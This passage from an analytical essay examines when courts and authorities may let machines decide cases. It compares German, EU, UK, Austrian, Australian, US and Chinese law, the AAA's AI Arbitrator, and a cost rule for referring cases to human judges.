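| Child's residence | Very large | A great deal | Only for the future | Parents can, the child can't | Sometimes |
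| Prison sentence | Very large | A great deal | Not the time served | Doubtful | Sometimes |
| Appeal on a new point of law | Small or large for the parties, large for others | A great deal | Yes, but slowly | Not on behalf of others | Always |

A parking penalty is the easiest case for a machine on every criterion. Nobody expresses moral condemnation by fining a driver for staying 20 minutes too long, and it hardly matters to the driver whether the decision-maker owns a car. But a human should be able to hear the driver's excuse and cancel the penalty, for example if he overstayed because his passenger had collapsed. Small stakes in each case can also hide large stakes overall. A program that misreads one badly worded sign could fine 50,000 people, none of whom has enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

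The criteria begin to conflict in personal injury claims. The stakes alone would give the case to a judge, since the damages may be the most important money the claimant ever receives, but much of the work is arithmetic. If a cyclist with a broken wrist missed 20 weeks of work at £600 a week and paid £1,500 for physiotherapy, she has lost £13,500. Setting a sum for her pain is harder, and English judges do it using published ranges based on earlier awards. Vos calls the whole assessment "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise", and cites a French report by Le Club des Juristes that recommends considering algorithms for such claims.

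That is slightly too strong. If the cyclist played the violin every evening and now can't, someone has to decide what the loss is worth, and earlier awards may offer no close comparison. But the range limits how wrong the program can be, an appeal court can correct the sum, and both sides can consent. Here consent and reversibility should matter more than the size of the claim, as long as the cyclist can reach a judge before she needs the money too badly to refuse the program's figure.

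Eviction can require a value judgment, even if it looks just as mechanical at first. A program can add up the four months' rent a tenant owes. But she may tell the court that she lost her job, her son is ill and she starts a new job in three weeks. If the law allows a postponement, the court has to weigh her home against the income of the landlord, who may himself be behind with his mortgage. Both can state their claims in money, but comparing the amounts doesn't settle the decision. An eviction is also hard to reverse. If she wins an appeal after someone else has moved in, she probably won't get the flat back.

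Briggs would leave decisions about people's homes to human judges, and the arguments support him. A tenant facing eviction needs someone who can respond to what she says and who will answer for the decision. Her consent to a machine's decision would prove little if the landlord had put it in the lease. Delay is harder to weigh, because it helps the tenant stay but may ruin the landlord. A program that calculates the arrears and brings urgent cases forward would help both of them and leave the decision to the judge.

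In a dispute over where a child should live, two parents who distrust each other's lawyers, and perhaps the judge, may both prefer that a program decide. Vos now accepts that some would. But the child hasn't agreed, and even with the parents' consent, somebody still has to make a value judgment, weighing her schooling against living with her brother. Vos also suggests that in cases about children, acceptance of the decision may depend less on whether the court found the right answer than on whether society empathises with the outcome.

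A judge who later reviews where a child lives can't give back the year she spent in the wrong home. These decisions therefore need care, but they equally need speed, because delay also uses up her childhood. They should stay with human judges, and people who hold that view should support funding enough judges to hear the cases promptly.

Nearly every criterion favors leaving prison sentences to human judges. The stakes are as high as they get in most countries, nobody can return the years, and the sentence expresses how seriously society takes what the offender did. The arguments from role reversal and answerability are also most persuasive here. The difficult objection is that human judges treat similar defendants unequally. A man who gets nine years from one judge, when the judge next door would have given him three, might reasonably prefer to be sentenced by a program. Defendants already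 give up some protections when they plead guilty, so it isn't absurd to ask whether he should be allowed to choose the program.

A defendant shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a human or a machine sentences him, because the victim and the public also have an interest in who condemns him and for what. Unequal sentencing by different judges is still an injustice, but guidelines and appeals can reduce it by limiting each judge's discretion while keeping a human responsible for the sentence.

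The criteria conflict most sharply in an appeal on a new point of law. Suppose the painter with the spraying robot loses and appeals over €800. Stakes, consent and reversibility all seem to favour a machine, since the sum is small, both parties may want a quick answer, and the legislature can change the rule later. But the decision will govern every painter who uses a robot and every customer who hires such a painter, and those people haven't consented or had a chance to speak. Novelty should therefore outweigh the low stakes of the individual claim, which means a court that sorted its cases by value alone would wrongly send this one to a machine.

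## Where the law forbids or permits automated decisions

Existing laws already reserve some decisions for humans, usually by applying a test rather than by listing kinds of case, such as evictions or prison sentences. Depending on the law, the test may concern the kind of judgment a decision requires, how much of the work a machine does, the field in which the machine operates, which institution decides, or whether the output legally counts as a decision. An automated order for €800 could pass one test and fail another.

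### No discretion and no margin of appreciation

Germany comes closest to forbidding the full automation of decisions that require value judgments. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, introduced in 2017, covers administrative acts, which are formal decisions by an authority on individual matters, such as permits or fee notices. Under the German text reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may fully automate such an act only if another legal provision allows it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation).

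German lawyers use both terms narrowly. Discretion is a choice between outcomes once the legal conditions are met, as when an authority "may" grant a permit under a statute. An authority has a margin of appreciation when courts largely defer to its assessment of whether those conditions are met, as they do when an examiner grades an oral exam.

In *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain that the section requires the legislature, not the authority, to choose which procedures to automate. On one common reading, it also limits automation to simple matters that software can handle and courts can fully review. They found only a few examples in practice, mainly vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which German households pay to fund public radio and television.

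*§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, in Gesetze Bayern's official text, lets broadcasters fully automate fee notices under the same condition as section 35a. If the fee is €18 a month and a household has missed six payments, it owes €108. Calculating that amount requires no discretion, so a program may send the notice.

A household can also apply for a waiver. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 4 Befreiungen von der Beitragspflicht, Ermäßigung*, the broadcaster must grant one in cases of special hardship. An earlier version said that it "may" do so, which gave it discretion and would have ruled out automation. The broadcaster now has no choice of outcome. If courts also decide for themselves what special hardship means, the broadcaster has no margin of appreciation either, and a program could apparently refuse the waiver without breaking the rule on automated decisions.

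Some hardship cases are easy to compute. The statute's example is a person who was refused a welfare benefit because her income exceeded the limit by less than the fee. If she is €10 over the limit and the fee is €18, paying it would push her below the limit, so she qualifies. But suppose another woman is €40 over the limit and spends €60 a month on visits to her sick mother. Deciding whether that is special hardship takes a value judgment, even though German law may not call it discretion.

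Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see the same problem in phrases like "prevailing public interest". A court can fully review how an authority applies such a phrase, so legally there is only one correct result. But the software that authorities mostly use can't work it out. Some scholars would therefore read section 35a as excluding these decisions too. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that the section's legislative history doesn't support this reading.

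The German test therefore depends less on whether a decision involves value judgments than on who makes the final judgment. This is defensible because a human judge can correct a program's assessment of hardship but may have to accept an authority's exercise of discretion. But judicial correction helps only people who go to court, and few would sue over €18 a month.

Parliament added a requirement that authorities using automatic systems consider relevant details from the person concerned that the automated procedure would miss. A bill from the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, one of Germany's state parliaments, put the same duty into state law. So if a household writes that its flat burned down in March, the authority must consider the letter even if its software reads only dates and account numbers.

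The general act doesn't specify how such a letter reaches an official, but tax law does. Tax offices may automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Such a reason exists if the office's risk software flags the return, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for a person's attention in a special section of the form. This test adapts more easily to new technology than a ban on discretion does. But the criteria for flagging returns are confidential, so taxpayers can't tell why an official looked at one return and not another.

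Bavaria's digital law of 2022 goes further by dropping the ban on automating discretionary decisions, but it requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings in person. An Austrian ministerial draft, described in the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, would allow full automation even where an authority has some discretion, for example if the authority can settle in advance how to use it. People could opt out at the start, and an objection afterwards would cancel the decision and send the case to a human. Authorities could therefore exercise discretion through general instructions, with objections as the safeguard for cases that the instructions don't fit.

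Germany has kept its stricter rule so far. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) recommended extensive changes to the Administrative Procedure Act, mostly about electronic communication, but none to section 35a.

According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, most scholars think that an automated act without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but not void. The person concerned must challenge it in time or remain bound by it. If a program made a decision for which the law required discretion, the flaw is more serious and the act may be void.

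Section 35a applies to authorities, not courts, but the German Code of Civil Procedure allows courts to process payment orders for undisputed debts by machine. The painter could apply for an order for his €800, and the court would issue it without examining whether the homeowner owed the money. She would have two weeks to object, and her objection would stop the order. If the painter still wanted his money, a judge would have to consider the streaks. The automated procedure does not assess whether he took reasonable care, so a homeowner who fails to object may have to pay for careless work.

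### A decision based solely on automated processing

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is directly binding in every member state, restricts decisions according to how automated they are. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whatever kind of judgment is involved, so it covers decisions about fixed fees as well as hardship waivers.

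Article 22 makes exceptions where automating the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented, and where EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Under the first two, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The third gives legislatures wide discretion. Germany's rule on broadcasting notices is one such authorisation, and Article 22 would not prevent a country from authorising automated small claims with suitable safeguards. A separate EU directive applies a similar rule to police and criminal justice authorities.

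Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee click "refuse" after a program recommends it. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the bank could not explain how the score was produced.

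The Court was considering a company and a bank, but its reasoning could also apply to a court that gives judges an 82% score for the painter. If judges nearly always follow the score, the decision arguably happens when the program produces the score, before any judge sees the file. Decision support would then be a fully automated decision in law as well as in practice.

Proving how strongly a person relied on a score is much harder than checking whether a human took part. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks this uncertainty weakens legal protection. Suppose a program drafts 1,000 orders and a judge signs 980 of them. She may have signed them without reading them, or she may have read every file and found that the program was right 980 times. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require other evidence, such as how long she had each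 file open or whether she noticed errors planted as a test.

People subject to automated decisions can also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which procedure and principles had actually been applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. The ruling gives legal force to part of what Danaher wanted from legitimate public decisions, but only for decisions that Article 22 covers.

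When it left the EU, the United Kingdom kept Article 22, which prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with listed exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D, which permit most of these decisions as long as the organisation tells the person, lets her respond, and gives her a way to contest the result and get a human to intervene. Under the new articles, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

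Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. These conditions might protect value judgments more than they first appear to, because many hardship pleas would include such data. A tenant who asks to postpone her eviction because her son is ill, for example, has put health data into the case. But the protection is partly accidental, since a tenant whose only excuse is that she lost her job would get less of it, even though a court has just as much to weigh in her case.

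Requiring "meaningful" human involvement is better than requiring human involvement alone, since a signature after 54 seconds would probably not qualify. But the Act lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. A government under pressure to clear a backlog could set a low standard, and its own departments would be among the first to benefit.

Data protection law doesn't by itself give anyone the power to decide cases, so a statute that assigns a decision to a judge still applies even where data rules would allow automation. Britain's Parliament changed such statutes for some minor crimes in the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, which provides for automatic online convictions for certain offences that carry no prison sentence. A defendant who pleads guilty and agrees to the procedure receives a fixed penalty without a magistrate considering the case, and a court can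 later set aside an unjust conviction. The procedure involves almost no judgment because legislators have already set the penalty and the defendant has admitted the facts.

### Courts as a high-risk field

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly by field of use. Its list of high-risk uses, which are legal but come with extra duties, includes AI meant to help judges research a case, interpret its facts and the relevant law, or work out how that law applies. A language model that drafts a judgment on the streaks in the hallway would qualify. So would similar tools in arbitration and other private dispute resolution, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

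Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and the Act expressly mentions that they should be aware of automation bias. These duties do more for the judge than for the homeowner, because they ensure that somebody can reject the draft but don't ensure that anybody will have time to read it.

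The Act's clearest statement about judges is in recital 61, according to which "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain why a law exists and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties. None of the Act's operative articles forbids a machine to decide a court case. A country that wanted to automate small claims would have to meet the high-risk requirements and explain why its system was compatible with the recital, but it could argue that the recital alone doesn't forbid the system.

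The high-risk rules do not cover all court software. The recital exempts purely administrative help, such as anonymising judgments or passing messages between staff. The Act also exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. A program that sorts defendants' replies into categories might qualify for this second exemption, even though putting a complaint about bad work in the wrong category could decide the case.

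The Act also covers only AI systems. It generally excludes software that just carries out rules written by people, such as a program that adds interest to a debt. It probably would not have covered Robodebt either, which harmed people by dividing their annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight. A law limited to AI can therefore miss simple formulas, even ones that do more harm than a language model.

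Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. In the bail example, a score based only on the defendant's age and neighbourhood would probably be illegal, but one that also used objective facts connected with a crime might be only high-risk, and a judge could then consider it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court systems and most others on the list, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European court that buys a drafting tool has to rely mainly on data protection law, its national constitution and human rights law.

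### Whether a machine can be a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain. It entitles everyone to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court determines their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. The article doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human, since its drafters had no reason to specify this in 1950.

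The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on whether a program can be a tribunal, but its earlier judgments support arguments on both sides. It has defined a tribunal by its function, which is to decide matters within its competence by applying rules of law and following a prescribed procedure. A program could arguably do that. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), however, the Court held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. A program might be competent enough, but it is hard to see how it could show integrity. But the case concerned a minister's irregular appointment of judges, so the Court had no reason to consider non-human judges.

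Judicial independence may be a greater obstacle than the lack of a human judge. If a justice ministry runs the program and can raise the cut-off from 80% to 95% overnight, it can change the outcome of thousands of cases without a new law. A ministry that gave judges such an instruction would plainly violate their independence. A private supplier raises a similar problem if it can update the model while cases are pending, particularly if it is also a party to some of them. A state could reduce these risks by locking the program and having an independent body approve each change.

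It is less clear whether a program would count as impartial. It has no grudge against the painter or friendship with the homeowner's lawyer, so it may pass the Court's test for personal bias. But the Court also asks whether a tribunal offers enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about its impartiality. If developers trained a model on default judgments, homeowners have a legitimate reason to doubt that it will treat them fairly, and secrecy about its training would add to that doubt.

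States may be able to avoid the question by automating only the first decision. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), an authority had fined a driver DM 60 after he hit a parked car. The Court accepted that administrative authorities may punish minor offences as long as the person can take the case to a tribunal that meets the requirements of Article 6. The same reasoning seems to allow a machine to decide first if a human court can then examine both the facts and the law. An appeal limited to points of law would not be enough for the homeowner, who needs a judge to look at her photographs.

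National constitutions can be more explicit about who must decide. Austrian law gives people a right to a decision by the judge assigned to them under the court's allocation of cases. According to the explanatory notes to Austria's draft, an administrative court's written judgment must therefore identify that judge. An agency's notice doesn't need to name anyone in this way, because an official stamp is enough to show which authority issued it. The same calculation could thus be valid from an agency but invalid from a court, which makes this a purely institutional test.

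International bodies have mostly supported keeping human judges, but in non-binding documents. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report to the General Assembly that people should have access to a human judge. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) treat AI as an aid to judges, who remain responsible for their decisions.

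China's Supreme People's Court was firmer in an opinion of December 2022, which says that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is for reference only, judges may choose not to use it, and whoever decides the case bears the responsibility. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, cites research describing the country's "smart courts", which have handled small civil claims since 2019, as relying on algorithmic decision-making to reduce backlogs. That description is somewhat at odds with the opinion. The opinion also encourages software that warns of judgments that deviate from those in similar cases. A judge who is formally free to ignore the software may still know that her superiors will see the warning.

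In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy in July 2025 that prohibits the state's lower courts from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. Judges and staff who violate it can face disciplinary proceedings.

| Document | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 of the European Convention | An independent and impartial tribunal, with no express mention of humans | All 46 member states |
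| UN Special Rapporteur's report | Access to a human judge | Nobody |
| UNESCO guidelines | Human responsibility for decisions | Nobody |
| Chinese Supreme People's Court's opinion | AI only assists, and judges decide | Chinese courts, as an instruction from above, though it isn't a statute |
| Kerala High Court's policy | No findings or judgments by AI | Judges and staff of Kerala's lower courts |

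The only treaty in the table is also the only document that doesn't clearly reserve decisions for humans. The guidelines are more explicit, probably in part because they aren't binding. But a court that has to interpret "tribunal" may still cite them as evidence of what lawyers around the world now take the word to mean.

### Whether there was a decision at all

All these tests assume that somebody or something has made a decision. An Australian case put that assumption in doubt. In 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter that its computer had generated from details an official had entered into a template. According to the letter, he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office then told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed more than A$300,000 in interest.

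In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it, regardless of the letter's wording. The judgment binds lower federal courts in Australia, unless a statute provides otherwise.

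In this case, the requirement of human thought protected the authority that used a machine, although it might seem to protect people against machines. The tax office could disown the letter because nobody there had thought about it, and Pintarich had to live with the consequences. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how authorities now make decisions. If a letter's validity depends on what went on in an official's head, which people can't see, they can't safely rely on any letter.

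Some Australian statutes, including the social security legislation, treat a computer's output as the decision of the official responsible for it. This makes an automated decision valid and gives people something to appeal against, but it also attributes to an official a decision she may never have known about.

Austria's Constitutional Court took nearly the opposite view of its own constitution in 1987. According to the Austrian draft's explanatory notes, the Court held that an official decision need not originate in any particular person's actual mental act. The authority must instead have a determining influence over the process, and the document must show which authority issued it and that a computer produced it. Ordinary Austrian statutes are stricter and generally require a human to approve each written decision. Without that approval, the decision never legally comes into existence.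 The draft would remove this requirement for suitable matters.

Determining influence is a more useful test than a mental process because someone can check it from outside. With coded rules, the head of an authority can approve the program once, and each result then follows from what she approved. According to the notes, this reasoning doesn't carry over easily to systems that learn, because nobody can work out the individual results from the program in advance. It would be even harder to say that a language model was carrying out the authority's will if it drafted different orders for the same file on different days.

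In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the program's secret method, that its scores described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

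The court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. A judge in Wisconsin may consider such a score but may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. Reports containing the score must warn that its method is a trade secret, that it relies on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, but lawyers elsewhere cite it often.

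*Loomis* and *SCHUFA* both depend on how much weight a score carried, but the two courts assess that weight differently. In Wisconsin, a judge can largely satisfy the rule by explaining what else supported the sentence. The European Court looked at what the bank did with the score in practice. The war crimes experiment suggests that the European approach is safer, since judges' written reasons can leave out something that influenced them. A judge who would have imposed four years in prison without the score could sincerely give independent reasons for imposing six.

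In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a Nevada case from August 2026, a man made a more extreme allegation. He sued a state judge in federal court, claiming that she had relied entirely on AI to rule in his case. Judges normally have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious or mistaken ones. The plaintiff argued that a ruling without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that by delegating all her decision-making the judge had acted in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction".

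The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the case because the state judge's ruling was a judicial act and therefore covered by immunity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the ruling concerned a case before the state judge, and nothing suggested that she had issued it outside her chambers. The alleged lack of thought made no difference, unlike in *Pintarich*, but the courts were answering different questions. The Australian judges decided whether a tax letter had legal effect, while Navarro decided only whether a judge could be sued.

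The Nevada decision therefore doesn't establish that judges may let AI decide their cases, or that a ruling made this way would be valid. It also doesn't establish that this judge used AI, because a court considering immunity can assume the allegations are true and still dismiss the claim. Eugene Volokh, writing on Reason, points out that a litigant can still raise the objection in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint. To succeed, the litigant would need evidence of how the judge used the software, and she and her staff may be the only people who have it.

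## Ways for humans and machines to share a decision

The plaintiff in the Nevada case complained of a judge who had supposedly left everything to AI. Most proposals leave her something to do. A court could use any of these arrangements, or several at once:

- It divides cases by type, so that a program decides some kinds of case and judges decide the rest.
- It divides each case by question, so that a program calculates or predicts and a judge does the weighing.
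- A program drafts every decision and a judge approves, changes or rejects the draft.
- A program decides, and the loser can appeal to a judge.
- A program decides, but only if both parties have agreed to it.

Somebody makes the value judgment under each of these, though not always the person whose name is on the order.

### Dividing by type of case, and the Estonian robot judge

When a court divides cases between humans and machines by type, the most important value judgment is where to draw the boundary. For the cases machines decide, the values are fixed before any case arrives. German payment orders and British online convictions for minor offences both work this way. The boundary is usually simple, such as whether the defendant has disputed the debt.

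People often cite Estonia as the country that went much further. In March 2019, Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the program would analyse the documents and decide claims of less than €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. That would have been a machine decision with appeal, the fourth arrangement in the list, and it would have covered contested cases too.

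The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and says that no such project, or even ambition, had existed in the Estonian public sector.

In 2022, one department of one Estonian courthouse handled payment orders for the whole country. Court officials ran the procedure with software that tracked deadlines and generated and sent all the documents, which needed no signature. The officials still checked some things by hand, such as debtors' addresses. The ministry planned to automate the procedure, which it said accounted for about half of all civil cases. Njord Law's figures for 2020, taken from the courts' yearbook, give a slightly higher share of 58%, based on 45,566 payment-order applications and 33,658 other civil matters.

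More than half of Estonia's civil caseload was already close to automatic, without AI weighing any of the claims. Software could handle them because the procedure requires so little assessment and, as in Germany, a debtor's objection removes the claim from it. The ministry did not rule out AI that assists judges, but its two machine-learning projects under way in 2022 were for transcribing hearings and anonymising judgments.

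### Dividing by question

A court can also divide a single case between a program and a judge. In the bail example, the program estimated the risk of harm, and the judge weighed that harm against jailing the defendant. She made the value judgment, at least if the program's definition of harm didn't already contain one.

Frankfurt's local court tested a version of this on air passengers' claims for delay compensation. The court receives thousands of these claims every year, and most of them are similar. The prototype, called Frauke, extracted details such as the flight and the length of the delay from the parties' documents. The judge decided who won, and Frauke provided passages from the court's earlier judgments for her to use in writing the decision.

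Under the EU rules in force during the test, a passenger who arrived four hours late on a flight of 1,300 kilometres was owed €250. The airline did not have to pay if it showed that extraordinary circumstances had caused the delay and that it could not have avoided them even by taking all reasonable measures. Software can find the distance and the delay in a file. In Frankfurt, the judge still decided whether the airline should have kept a spare crew at the airport in case of a storm, which is a question about what is reasonable, much like whether a painter should have put on a second coat.

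The passages could still influence her a little. If the collection has a polished paragraph on storms and nothing on a passenger who gives birth on board, she can write up the storm case in two minutes but needs an hour for the birth. The software makes the usual judgment easier, though it doesn't block an unusual one the way the bank's form blocked a wrong entry.

### A machine's draft and a human's approval

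When a program drafts the whole decision, it produces a value judgment before any human does, and the human must then adopt or replace that judgment.

The American Arbitration Association, a private non-profit body, runs the best-documented system of this kind. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch on 3 November 2025, when the service took only two-party construction disputes without a hearing. According to the service's own page, *AI Arbitrator*, it now takes commercial disputes as well. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the underlying model was trained on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards, so it has probably learned past arbitrators' ideas of what counts as acceptable work.

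A case goes through these steps:

1. The parties upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and each party checks that the summary of its own material is right.
2. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. The parties can comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues.
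4. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

This design is better than handing somebody a finished draft, because the arbitrator can correct the question before the AI answers it and the parties can catch an omission early. If the painter and the homeowner used it, she would see at the second step whether the summary mentioned the streaks, and could make sure it did. In a court whose form had no box for bad work, she would discover the omission only when she lost. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so she couldn't object if the analysis treated the streaks as trivial.

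The American Arbitration Association is not quite consistent about who decides. It says on its web page that the tool does not make decisions on its own. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), however, the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues as the award. The wording in the rules seems more accurate, because an arbitrator who approves a draft unchanged has legally made the decision, but the machine proposed every value judgment in it.

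The rules set no minimum time for her review, and the award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, except in unusual circumstances. Once it is out, she can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The software also picks her from the association's roster, so it selects the person who will check its work. The rules don't specify how it chooses. Choosing by expertise or at random would be harmless, but it would be worrying if the software came to favour arbitrators who approve drafts quickly. If a party objects to an arbitrator on grounds such as bias, the software also selects the replacement.

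A claim costs $2,500 to file. The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster than usual, figures it attributes to early results. *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the same percentages and reports that the tool had not issued any awards by March, so the figures can't rest on many cases.

The projected times are also hard to reconcile. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* gives the association's forecast as 30 to 45 days until the award, compared with the usual 60 to 75 for a small case decided on documents. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice what the association advertises. The rules allow ten business days for each of four steps: the respondent agrees to the procedure, the claimant files evidence, the respondent answers and the claimant replies. If both sides use all of this time, eight weeks pass before the parties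 comment on the summaries. The forecast therefore holds only if the parties file early. AI can shorten the arbitrator's reading, but the parties' steps take up most of the schedule.

ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian firm, gives its arbitrators less to do in a service for small disputes that it launched in August. The AI makes the findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then checks that the reasoning is sound before the award is released. The company says a case takes less than two months and costs a fixed fee. Checking that reasoning is sound is a narrower task than deciding whether one agrees with it. A reviewer who checks only soundness might approve an award for either side, in which case the AI would decide who wins.

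Drafting tools have been planned for criminal courts too. In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the island's courts, announced a tool for drafting judgments in cases of drink-driving and of helping fraudsters, for example by lending them a bank account. The judge was to correct the draft and remain responsible for it. These offences are common and their judgments are repetitive. In a drink-driving case, a breath test can settle most of the question of guilt, but it doesn't determine the sentence. If a draft proposes three months, the judge sees that number before she has thought of one herself, and the anchors in the seven-country experiment appear to have affected the sentences judges gave.

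It is very hard to establish afterwards whether an arbitrator properly reviewed a draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that an apparently novel decision in Canada set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, which leaves open how much reliance is too much and how anyone would detect it in an award with no invented cases. American courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, according to a legal scholar in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. In January 2026, California's Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The International Chamber of Commerce, another large arbitration body, has chosen guidance instead. Bolado (2026), in *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*, describes a coming framework that allows AI tools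 but keeps the arbitrator's mandate to decide. Neither a ban nor a framework would reveal whether an arbitrator had signed a draft without properly reviewing it.

### Machine decisions that people can appeal or refuse

If a program decides cases and the loser may appeal, a human reviews only the cases that are appealed. The program makes the value judgments in the rest, which will include nearly all disputes over small sums.

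The cost of an appeal strongly affects how many people file one. Suppose the homeowner has lost and owes €800. An appeal would cost her a €100 fee and a day's pay of €120. With a 25% chance of winning, her expected gain is €200, which is less than the €220 cost, so she pays the painter, even though one in four people in her position should have won. Her chance would have to be above 27.5% to make the appeal worthwhile. A free appeal removes that barrier, but then every debtor who wants another three months has a reason to appeal, and the judges have their old caseload again. A court could refund the fee to people who win, but this only helps those who have good cases and can afford to pay the fee up front.

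Requiring consent means that the parties agree, before anyone knows who will lose, to accept the machine's value judgment. This answers the objection that the state imposed the judgment on them, provided they had a real choice.

The American Arbitration Association requires consent as well as a human arbitrator. If the respondent declines, the case goes through ordinary arbitration and the claimant gets her $2,500 back. Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards by March partly to the consent requirement. A version without the arbitrator would probably attract even less interest, and the association has said that nobody would trust an AI that produced an answer two seconds after someone pressed a button.

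The association also offers weaker forms of commitment. Parties can agree at the start that the award will be advisory. One party alone can use a simulator, which gives a non-binding prediction based on that party's documents. The painter could use it to find out whether his claim looks strong, though his documents probably contain little about the streaks. These options are cheap, but an advisory award doesn't get the painter paid if the homeowner ignores it.

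### Referring single cases to a human

All five arrangements set in advance when a human takes part. Another approach is to choose case by case. The American Arbitration Association's rules let its staff remove a case that doesn't fit the platform. A court with tens of thousands of claims would want to automate that choice too, and computer scientists have developed a method for it called learning to defer.

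The rule behind it compares expected losses. Let *m* be the chance that the machine decides a case wrongly, *h* the chance that a judge would, *K* how bad a wrong decision is, and *c* the cost of the judge's review. The court should refer the case when

*Kh* + *c* < *Km*

which is the same as *m* − *h* > *c*/*K*. In words, the judge has to be better than the machine by enough to pay for her time.

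If the burden of one hearing is the unit (*c* = 1) and we assume that a wrong decision is five times as bad (*K* = 5), a referral is worthwhile only when the judge's error rate is at least 20 percentage points lower than the machine's. Judges get 6% of these claims wrong, so the machine's error rate must be at least 26%.

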